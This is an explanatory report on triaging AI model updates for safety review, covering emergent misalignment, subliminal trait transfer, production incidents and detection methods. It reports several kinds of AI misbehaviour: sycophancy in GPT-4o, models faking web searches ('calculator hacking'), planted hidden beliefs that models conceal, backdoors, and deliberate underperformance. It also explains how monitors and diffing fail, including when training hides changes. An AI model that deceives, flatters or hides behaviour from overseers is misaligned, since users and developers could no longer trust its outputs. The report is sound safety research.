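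Safety also depends on when training stops. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and was still as well aligned as its counterpart trained on secure code. It became misaligned only later. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Less training was therefore safer, but the last safe step ranged from 8 to 36, and a developer watching only the coding score would have seen little change as the misalignment appeared. By contrast, training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models tested do worse on the same alignment questions, and stopping early could not prevent this without losing much of what the models had learned of the task.

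Domingues and colleagues held the training procedure fixed and varied everything else. They trained eight open models on 13 data sets and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, outside the subject of the training. For each behaviour they computed

Δ = (r_new − r_old)/(1 − r_old)

where r is the share of answers that show the behaviour. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the behaviour has become as common as it can be. Averaged over behaviours and data sets, Δ was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of the first figure may reflect lost ability, and the second may be low because the adapter reached the attention layers in only 16 of that model's 64 layers. Each combination had only one training run. Even so, the spread is wide enough to show that a verdict on one model's update says little about the same update to another.

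Their results also suggest that quick tests can miss safety problems. The models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions from the original study, but on the longer test their discrimination score had risen by 0.18.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical and finds the effect brittle. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but largely because of the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. This is a reason to doubt that emergent misalignment reflects a deep change in a model. It doesn't help much with triage, though, because few reviewers would think to check the length of the training answers. Prediction may still be possible by other means. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in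 *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict alignment scores after fine-tuning from the model's internal activity beforehand.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Developers often train one model on the output of another, a practice called distillation. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can pass on traits that appear nowhere in the text. The researchers prompted a "teacher" model to love owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed anything that was not a number. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, according to the later journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

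Misalignment spread in the same way. The teacher this time was GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code, and the researchers also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the controls. One control teacher had also trained on insecure code, but with prompts that explicitly asked for it. That teacher and its students stayed aligned. Adding a line of instruction to the insecure-code data thus prevented the misalignment, though it barely changed the data's size or content.

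A triage model that read the training data would have seen only numbers, and the useful clue was where they came from. Cloud and colleagues tried to detect the trait with language models and by inspecting many examples by hand, but neither method found it reliably.

They also proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. Suppose that the teacher and student start from the same weights, and that the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ_T. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is approximately

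Δ_S ≈ η E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)] Δ_T

where x is an input, J(x) describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights, E is an average over inputs, and η is a positive step size. Multiplying by Δ_T gives

Δ_T · Δ_S ≈ η E‖J(x)Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. The result gives only the direction of one small step, so it does not show that the effect will be large. It also requires the student and teacher to share a starting point, and in the experiments traits passed only between models with the same or closely matched origins. A developer that trains a new version of a model on the previous version's output will often meet that condition.

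Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was fragile in small open models. A Qwen model originally named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving model, it did so in 1% of answers with an adapter of rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. Training all the weights instead of an adapter removed the effect. Testing without the system prompt used in training lowered the rank-32 figure to 12.9%.

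The paper's title is probably too strong, since Cloud and colleagues also produced subliminal learning in a simple image classifier that used no adapter. But both findings are still evidence against sorting updates by size, because the middle-sized adapter was the worst and a later edit to the system prompt could bring out a trait that earlier tests had missed. The trait can also spread beyond text. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained on numbers shifted their representations of images towards the teacher's trait by 5.44% on average, while students of a neutral teacher did not.

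### What happened in production

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Together they seem to have weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because the users had reacted well. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the old version.

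Triage by size would have sent this update to light review. OpenAI expected it to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. A full review might have missed the problem too, because the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The only warning came from people who had spent time talking to the model, so a triage system that ignored their unease would have repeated the mistake. OpenAI has since concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to treat such signals as grounds for blocking a launch.

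xAI's chatbot Grok failed twice in 2025 without any reported change to its weights. In May it began to bring up theories of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the company's statement in VentureBeat, and whoever made it had got round the company's code review. Triage of any kind would have been useless here, because the change never entered the queue.

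In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the chatbot had brought back obsolete instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* describes how one of those instructions led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that a few days earlier xAI had also edited Grok's published prompt to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. It is unclear how much each change contributed.

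Neither July change needed training, so a size rule would have cleared both. But a light review might well have been enough, provided it tested the assembled chatbot on a sample of real posts. Testing the language model alone, or reading the code change without seeing the prompt it produced, would not have helped.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in the software that serves its models, in August and September 2025. The first initially sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server. After engineers made a routine change on 29 August to how they distributed requests among servers, the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour two days later. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third appeared when engineers removed a workaround from December 2024, thinking they had fixed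 the problem that made it necessary. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that prepares code for the chips.

A size rule would have let the 29 August change skip full review, assuming anyone had classed it as a model update. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The compiler fault also depended on how many requests a chip handled together, so a full review on test servers could easily have missed it. Anthropic's remedy was to run quality tests continuously on the live system. The postmortem describes worse answers rather than dangerous ones, so this case is weaker evidence about safety than the other two.

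### Changes that are usually mild

These cases are well known because they went wrong. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, and its account describes withdrawing only one. Developers also make many smaller changes that nobody outside the company notices. Some may do harm that nobody has traced to them, but it would be surprising if most did.

The control groups in the experiments support this. For 12 of their 13 data sets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second version of each model on the same prompts with good answers, and misbehaviour barely rose in these versions. In the subliminal-learning experiments, student models with ordinary teachers stayed close to the original model.

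This is hard to reconcile with the damage that Qi and colleagues found after training on harmless data. The newer study used different models and a lower learning rate, and its control answers were examples of good conduct, whereas a data set like Alpaca mostly teaches a model to follow instructions. These differences probably explain much of the gap in results, but no experiment has separated their effects. Schreiber and Goldstein also saw some loss of alignment after training on secure code, so a well-meant data set does not guarantee a harmless update.

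Some precautions make an update milder. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, they removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept almost 98% of the task performance. Going back to an earlier, fully reviewed version should also be low-risk if the surrounding software has not changed. The learning rate is a measure of an update's size, so the idea that smaller updates are safer is partly right. It holds best for updates made with the same recipe, model and kind of data, and fails when a developer uses a single scale to rank a prompt edit, an adapter and a change to the servers.

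### How small changes add up

Even if every update is mild, a long series of them may not be. Suppose a model refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful test requests at its full review, and the developer clears any update that loses no more than 10 refusals compared with the version before it. If each of the next 20 updates loses 10, they all pass, and the model ends up refusing 790 requests and answering 210 instead of 10. At the rate of published updates mentioned earlier, fewer than two a month per company, this would take about 11 months.

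In general, if s₀ is the reference model's score and each update may move the score by up to t, then after n updates

|sₙ − s₀| ≤ nt

The drift reaches this limit when every update pushes the same way. If each update were as likely to add 10 refusals as to remove 10, the typical drift after 20 updates would be about 10 × √20, or 45 refusals. But updates often have a common cause that pushes them the same way. Training on users' ratings, as with GPT-4o, rewards agreeable answers every time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from users who object to its refusals. Many of these users have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it.

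A stricter tolerance between neighbouring versions would not solve the problem, because each step is hard to distinguish from sampling noise. If the developer tests each version on a new random sample of 1,000 requests, a fall from 99% to 98% is about the same size as the margin of error. The total fall from 99% to 79% is about 15 standard errors, which is far too large to be noise.

The developer should therefore compare each update with the last fully reviewed model, as the EU's code of practice requires for its "similarly safe" category. If the developer allows a total of 30 lost refusals, the fourth update in the example would fail this comparison and go to full review. This works whether the drift is accidental or someone has deliberately split a large change into small ones, and it requires little beyond keeping the old model or its scores.

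The reference can drift as well. If each full review accepts a slightly worse model, which then becomes the new reference, the same decline happens more slowly. A developer can prevent this by setting a fixed floor, such as 950 refusals, that no version may fall below. The comparison must also cover the whole system that users will use. GPT-4o's changes caused harm in combination, and Anthropic's repair failed because of a workaround from eight months earlier. The comparison can reveal drift only in behaviour that the developer measures. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process in April 2025, so comparing scores with an older GPT-4o would not have revealed the problem.

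## How would automated triage work, and how well do its signals predict trouble?

An automated triage system would gather evidence about a proposed update, use it to estimate the risk, and compare the estimate with a threshold. Researchers have built and tested most of the parts, and some predict trouble fairly well in narrow settings. None has a public record of sorting real updates into harmful and harmless ones.

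### One update, step by step

Suppose a developer has trained an adapter on 30,000 programming conversations to help its chat model write better code, and now wants to release it.

1. The engineer who trained the adapter files a change record. It names the reference model, the source of the training data and the training settings, and includes any test results so far. An update with an incomplete record goes straight to full review. Otherwise, leaving things out would be the easiest way to get an update cleared.
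2. The system collects signals, starting with the cheapest. The record already gives the type of update. Running a regression set takes minutes or hours, and replaying past conversations takes longer. If the cheap signals alone justify a full review, the system can skip the expensive ones.
3. A predictor combines the signals into a probability that the update is harmful, much as some software companies score code changes.
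4. The system compares this probability with the threshold and sends the adapter to full or light review.
5. It logs the record, the signals, the score, the threshold, its own version number and the route. Without this log, nobody could measure the system's errors after launch.

The third step needs some arithmetic. One simple method uses odds. Let p₀ be the base rate, and let Lᵢ be the likelihood ratio of signal i, meaning how many times more common the observed result is among harmful updates than among harmless ones. Then

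p/(1 − p) = [p₀/(1 − p₀)] × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

In this example, the base rate of harmful updates is 5% and the ratios are invented. Adapter training is twice as common among harmful updates as among harmless ones (L₁ = 2), a low drift score is half as common (L₂ = 1/2), and a clean replay of past conversations is a third as common (L₃ = 1/3). Together with the base rate, these ratios give p = 1.7%. If missing a harmful update is fifty times as bad as running a full review, the threshold is 2%, so the adapter falls below it and goes to light review.

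That result assumes the signals fail independently. The drift test and the replay both use ordinary requests, so they will often miss the same faults. If a clean replay after a low drift score is two-thirds as common among harmful updates as among harmless ones, p rises to 3.4% and the adapter goes to full review.

A developer could estimate such overlaps from past updates, but only if enough of them had been harmful. If it made two updates a month and 5% were harmful, collecting ten harmful ones would take more than eight years. Counting internal changes too would speed this up, but for a long time the developer would have to set the ratios by judgement or take them from experiments.

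### Update type and other facts known in advance

A developer knows an update's type and purpose before anyone runs the updated model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how well such facts predict damage to probes, one kind of safeguard. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) and flags, for example, a harmful request. The developer trains the probe once, on the original model, and doesn't retrain it after updates. If an update shifts the activations, the probe may go stale, meaning that it still runs but misclassifies the new model's activations.

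Duan used two small open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Four kinds of probe were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that are unsafe rather than just similar to unsafe ones. Duan trained each kind five times at each of six depths in the network, then applied 12 updates to the models. Some compressed versions of Gemma did not exist, which left 2,520 test cells, each a combination of model, probe, depth, training run and update.

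Duan measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop, and a probe that ended below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Cells | Large drops | Unusable afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | 1.5% | 0% |
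| Weight-only quantization | 240 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Activation-aware quantization | 120 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Adapter trained on a 4-bit model (QLoRA) | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

These counts imply that a very crude rule would work well. A developer who rechecked every probe after adapter training, and none after quantization, would catch 752 of the 768 large drops. The recall would be 98% and the flag rate 67%, both measured over probes rather than whole updates. The rule's weakness is its high flag rate, since more than half of the rechecks would find no large drop.

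To narrow the list, a developer has to know which probes are fragile, and that is hard to guess. Probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of cells, and probes for harmful requests in 36%. Probes that separate safe from unsafe requests had large drops in only 8%, even though some of the adapters had retrained the models' refusals.

Duan therefore trained predictors on facts available before any test of the updated model, such as the update type, the probe's original accuracy and the geometry of the original activations, and compared them with lookup tables of past averages. For a family of updates left out of the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage rose from 0.58 with the best table to 0.72 with the best predictor (1 would be a perfect ordering). For a model left out of the training data, it rose only from 0.64 to 0.67, which fell short of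 the margin Duan had set beforehand. This second case matters more, because a developer's next generation is always a new model.

When 30% of the cells could be rechecked, the predictor caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did. Duan calls its role "triage, not certification". The damage was also easy to repair in these models. In a smaller test, Duan ran the same unlabelled text through the old and new versions and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, which fixed all 111 stale cells.

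The study is the closest published match to a triage predictor, but a stale probe is a weakened safeguard, which doesn't by itself make the model harmful. The type of an update also doesn't show what the model learned from it. A predictor that used only these features could not distinguish an adapter trained on good code from one trained on insecure code, even though the second can make a model broadly misaligned.

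### Behavioural differences between versions

Once the new version is running, the simplest test is to compare its behaviour with the old one's. The drift statistic D from *RADE* is the share of test requests on which the type of outcome changes, so it picks up changes that totals would hide. If 15 of 1,000 requests go from refusal to answer and 15 others go from answer to refusal, the refusal rate stays the same, but D is 0.03. For triage, the developer should count the two directions separately, because 15 lost refusals are usually more worrying than 15 new ones. The developer also needs a baseline for noise, measured as D between two runs of the *old* version, because a model that samples its answers can treat the same request differently each time.

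*RADE* acknowledges that its method can miss changes in what an answer contains, which is a serious gap. The sycophantic GPT-4o update mostly replaced answers with worse answers, so D would probably have stayed close to zero.

A small test set can also miss rare changes. If none of n random requests shows a change, D could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 requests that is 0.3%, or 3,000 changed outcomes per million requests. Random requests also include few dangerous ones. *RADE* gives the example of an optimization that reduces average accuracy only slightly but concentrates its errors in rare, severe cases, so it recommends reporting results by severity. A developer could do this by reserving part of the test set for severe cases.

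*RADE* is a conceptual paper with no experiments, so the relation between D and harm has not been measured. Drift is still worth measuring because it takes little compute and shows a reviewer which requests to examine. A high value is a much stronger reason to look closely at an update than a low value is to clear one.

### Replaying real conversations

A regression set contains only the situations its writers thought of. OpenAI has tried to address this limit with deployment simulation, which uses real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method, and the accompanying paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gives the details.

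The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply. Grader models count how many replies fall into each category of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool or producing forbidden sexual content. The resulting rates forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once it is released, the developer runs the same count on real traffic to check the forecast.

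OpenAI applied this to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Its best-known result is that the simulation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time. Three conditions apply to that figure:

- It comes from 12 correct predictions out of 13, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to almost 100%.
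- It covers only forbidden content, because OpenAI's usual tests, which got 7 of the 13 right, exist only for those categories. Across all the tracked categories, the simulation was right 84% of the time.
- It counts only cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Nobody knows which cases those are until after the release.

A harder test is whether the simulation beats a forecast that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for 20 categories before looking at the real rates. The simulation came closer than the previous model's rates in 11 of the 20, and its average score was no better. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in three of the nine that changed less. This makes it more useful for triage than the overall results suggest, because triage is meant to detect large changes.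 But false predictions of change in the stable categories would send harmless updates to full review.

The worst error was an underestimate, which is the more dangerous kind. Some GPT-5 models engaged in calculator hacking, which meant using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A triage system relying on that forecast would have treated the problem as nearly solved.

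Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. They suspect the main one was a different sampling pipeline, which they have since fixed. If the two environments had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even with these differences, the median error across the releases was only a factor of 1.5.

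Rare failures are out of reach for a different reason. If a failure occurs in a share q of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n simulated ones is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−nq)

If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of producing an example. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at one case in 200,000 messages, and uses red-teaming and adversarial tests for anything rarer.

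The method also regenerates only a single reply, but more and more models work alone for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures before restoring access.

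Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent calls tools that change files or contact other services. OpenAI has another language model imitate those tools. To test the realism, OpenAI used a judge model to tell real final steps from simulated ones. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no extra help. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator had the original code, past tool results and read-only network access.

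Replay has two further advantages for triage. First, it looks natural to the model under test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones, but recognised nearly all of the traditional tests as tests. Second, replay can cover updates that don't change the weights, as long as the developer replays conversations through the complete system. This may matter a good deal, because Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often changed more while a model was in service than from one model to the next. Changing traffic could explain some of that, but so could edits to the system prompt and other adjustments during service, which are the updates a developer is most likely to approve without a full review.

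Outside groups can run a less accurate version using WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

### Comparing model internals

Drift tests and replayed conversations can reveal a problem only if the developer runs the model on an input that triggers it. Model diffing compares the two versions directly, through their weights, their activations or the probabilities they assign to words. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens this to version control in software, where a programmer reads only the lines that changed. Model diffing is attractive for triage because nobody has to guess in advance what might have gone wrong.

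One of the cheapest versions needs no access to the model's internals beyond its output scores. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, feed ordinary web text to the original and the fine-tuned model. At each position, both models give every token (a word or part of a word) a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The difference for token v in context x is

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_new(x) − ℓᵛ_old(x)

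The method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. A model fine-tuned on false facts about baking gives "cake" a slightly higher score even in text unrelated to food. A thousand texts, cut to 30 tokens each, are usually enough.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on a 70-billion-weight model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI scoring systems reward, and then to conceal them. The top tokens included "chocolate", which matches a planted belief that recipes score better with chocolate in them, and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another planted belief. At least a third of the 52 beliefs left such traces. Spanish or multilingual text revealed a further belief, about colour words in Spanish answers, so the choice of text limits what the method can find. The researchers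 could also compare the tokens with the list of planted beliefs. A reviewer without that list would have a useful lead but would still have to work out what "chocolate" meant.

Methods that read activations can find changes that aren't visible in the training text. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested one such method on ten purpose-built models with 1 to 9 billion weights, including examples of emergent misalignment and of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that looks meaningless to a reader. The method isolated internal directions that caused the new behaviour. Such methods are therefore a natural complement to reading the data, at least for models of this size.

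Examining a model's internals is not always worth the effort. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a method based on internal features with a language model that describes behavioural differences in plain words. The two did about equally well, and the language model tended to report broader behavioural differences, which are usually what a reviewer wants.

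The results can also be misleading in several ways. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which every feature that had seemed unique to one model disappeared when researchers changed how they trained the comparison tool. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes a related problem, which is that it is hard to show that a feature of the new model comes from the fine-tuning.

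Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several methods on the same test in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on, in copies of one model with 4 billion weights. The strongest method ranked a word naming the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, but the researchers had to know the word already to compute that rank.

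Comparisons of outputs or activations failed when training penalised the model for behaving unusually on ordinary text. Comparisons of weights failed when the researchers rearranged the network's hidden units, and no method withstood both. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, which showed that two apparent detections were false. This is a basic difficulty for triage, because every successful update changes something, and someone still has to decide whether the changes that diffing finds are harmful.

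### Automated auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that investigates another model. It sends the other model prompts, forms a hypothesis from the replies and designs the next test, as a human red-teamer would. Unlike a fixed test set, it can follow up on an odd reply.

Public detection rates come mainly from models with planted faults. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) used a model trained, like the one in the diffing experiment, to exploit false beliefs about scoring systems. An agent uncovered the hidden aim in about 13% of single investigations, and pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. By that measure, an auditing agent's failure to find a problem is only weak grounds for clearing an update.

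Kocher and colleagues had a GPT-5 agent question an original model and a fine-tuned version, then guess the subject of the fine-tuning. The agent did better when it also had a list of suspicious tokens from their diffing method, across every mixture of training data they tried. Combining signals this way may work better than adding up their separate scores.

Evidence from real releases is thin. Williams and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment that they know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the detection rate is one out of one. They judged this in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common, which made it easier to find. OpenAI continues to use the approach. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 3 December,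 lists adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests, monitoring and deployment simulation.

Human auditors are an imperfect standard too. Kocher and colleagues recount that some teams in the original contest to uncover the 52 planted beliefs failed after tens of hours of work. In another contest, auditors had to pick out, from a group of five models, two that deliberately underperformed, and they classified only one of the five correctly. Full review relies on similar people and methods, so it will miss some of the harmful updates that triage sends to it.

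A developer needs to know a triage agent's false alarm rate as well as its detection rate. An agent that flagged every update would catch every faulty one but save no work. Most published tests use models that the researchers know to be faulty, so they provide little evidence of how often an agent would flag a routine adapter by mistake. A developer could measure this by running its agent on a batch of old, fully reviewed updates.

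### A language model reading the documents

The simplest way to use a language model for triage is to give it the change record and ask how risky the update looks. No published study has measured how well this works on real model updates. The closest evidence is a test of a related skill, judging proposals for AI safety work.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between the two proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the best model's score is only just distinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026, for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and found that two scored near chance and one below it.

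The results are discouraging, but they bear on triage only indirectly. In *TASTE*, models choose the better of two proposals for work that nobody has done yet. A triage model would decide whether a single update is dangerous, using a change record that contains code, data sources and test results. A model with poor research taste could still detect that an engineer had deleted a safety instruction. The labels in *TASTE* are also expert opinions, whereas a triage model should be judged against what happened after release.

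Language models could not reliably find the hidden traits in Cloud and colleagues' number sequences. Change records can be just as uninformative. A model reading the record for the sycophantic GPT-4o update might well have approved it, given its good test scores.

A language model is probably more useful for enforcing documentation requirements. It can check that a record is complete, compare the engineer's summary with the actual code, and flag a supposedly cosmetic prompt edit that removes a child-safety rule. These checks can send updates to full review without letting the model clear any based on its general impression of risk.

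### Certified update regions

All of these signals are predictions, and a prediction can be wrong. An alternative is to prove in advance that a whole set of possible updates is acceptable. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region T around the current weights such that

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

Here θ′ is a possible set of new weights, φ measures failure on an example x with correct answer y, E is an average over such examples, and δ is the highest acceptable average. If φ is the error rate and δ is 5%, any weights inside T keep errors on the original task at or below 5%. The proof does not depend on the training data or method. If training pushes the weights outside T, the developer moves them back to a nearby point inside it.

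In practice the region is a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. To check a box, the researchers calculate, layer by layer, the highest and lowest values each number in the network could take with weights inside those limits. One check takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary run of the network. An optimizer then enlarges the box as long as the worst case stays acceptable.

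Because the developer has only a sample of examples, the guarantee needs a safety margin. For an error rate measured on N held-out examples, a 95% guarantee requires

measured worst case ≤ δ − √[ ln(20)/(2N) ]

With δ at 5% and 1,000 examples, the measured worst case has to be 1.1% or lower. With 10,000 examples it can be 3.8%.

This would make triage very simple, because an update inside the region would need no further test of the certified property. It would also deal with accumulated drift, because the proof covers every point in the region. The certified property would still hold after a hundred small updates, as long as the model stayed inside the region.

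The method is hard to apply to large models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a small network that reads handwritten digits, the last layer of an image classifier called ResNet18, and single layers that classify text for hate speech or sentiment. The text classifiers used the output of large language models, which stayed frozen. The calculated limits become less precise as a network gets deeper and wider, so the early layers of a large model could hardly change.

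A box can also be too small to be useful. In one digit experiment, accuracy on a new task was only 20% inside the basic box, but it rose to 73% when the researchers used a little data from the new task to decide which weights should have room to change.

Even a perfect certificate would cover only the property specified as φ, on inputs like those in the sample. Accuracy at detecting hate speech is easy to specify, unlike "does not flatter users into harm". The approach also does not apply to prompts, tools or servers. For now, its best use in triage is probably for small components such as safety classifiers, which developers retrain often and can test against a clear standard.

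The table sets the certified regions beside the six predictive signals. The costs are rough estimates.

| Method | Cost per update | Best evidence so far | Main blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Update type and advance facts | Almost nothing | Duan: large drops in about 1–3% of probe tests after quantization and 43–54% after adapter training | What the update taught the model; new model generations |
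| Behavioural drift | Minutes to hours of computing | None measured; *RADE* is conceptual | Worse content in the same type of answer |
| Replayed conversations | Hundreds of thousands of replies, each with grading | Williams and colleagues: right direction in 12 of 13 large changes | Failures rarer than 1 in 200,000; long tasks; new uses |
| Model diffing | Low for output scores, higher for activations | Kocher and colleagues: traces of at least a third of 52 planted beliefs | Whether a change is harmful; changes that training has hidden |
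| Auditing agents | Many long agent runs | Anthropic: 13% success for one investigation, 42% for many pooled | Rare triggers; unknown rate of false alarms |
| Reading the documents | Very low | *TASTE*: 60% agreement with experts, on a different task | Anything missing from the record |
| Certified regions | High once, then very low | Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues: proofs for small networks and single layers | Any property nobody specified; changes outside the weights |

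## How accurately can the effects of a software change be predicted?

Software engineers have studied how to predict the effects of a change since the early 1970s, and have sometimes counted the effects they missed. AI developers have hardly any such counts for model updates, so software offers the best available evidence of how well this kind of prediction works. Tools can prove that some code changes leave most of a program's behaviour unchanged, and statistical predictors identify risky changes far better than chance. But experienced developers at Ericsson foresaw only about a third of the parts they ended up changing, and a leading type of tool missed almost half of the real effects.

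Engineers use the term change-impact analysis for working out what a proposed change will affect before anyone makes or releases it. A small change can need this as much as a large one. *Impact Analysis*, by Jönsson and Lindvall, cites a 1983 account of some of the world's most expensive programming errors, each caused by changing a single digit in a previously correct program.

### Estimated and actual impact

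An engineer starts with the parts of the system that the change will obviously touch, then adds the parts that those edits might affect in turn. The result is the estimated impact set, E. Once the change is finished, the parts that it really affected form the actual impact set, A. Two fractions measure how well E matches A:

precision = |E ∩ A| / |E|  and  recall = |E ∩ A| / |A|

Precision is the share of predicted effects that were real, and recall is the share of real effects that someone predicted. Recall here is measured across the parts of a system affected by one change, while recall in triage is measured across the harmful updates among many.

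Suppose an online shop runs on ten files: tax, basket, checkout, invoice, email, refunds, catalogue, search, login and help. A developer plans to change how the tax file rounds amounts. The change will affect four files: tax, basket, invoice and refunds.

Dependency tracing is one way to predict the effects of a software change. A tool records which files in the source code use which others, then follows those links outward from the changed file. For example, if the tax file changes, the tool lists basket and invoice, which use tax, as well as checkout, which uses basket, and email, which uses invoice. It misses refunds, which reads old tax amounts from a shared database and never calls the tax file.

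Another way is to mine past changes. Of the last 20 commits (recorded sets of edits) that changed tax, 15 also changed basket, 12 changed refunds and 11 changed search. Search appears only because one engineer used to save unrelated work in the same commit. If the tool lists every file that changed in at least half of these commits, it finds refunds but misses invoice, a new file with almost no history.

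| Method | Files predicted | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependency tracing | tax, basket, checkout, invoice, email | 3/5 = 60% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Mining past changes | tax, basket, refunds, search | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Files on either list | all of the above (seven files) | 4/7 = 57% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Files on both lists | tax, basket | 2/2 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |

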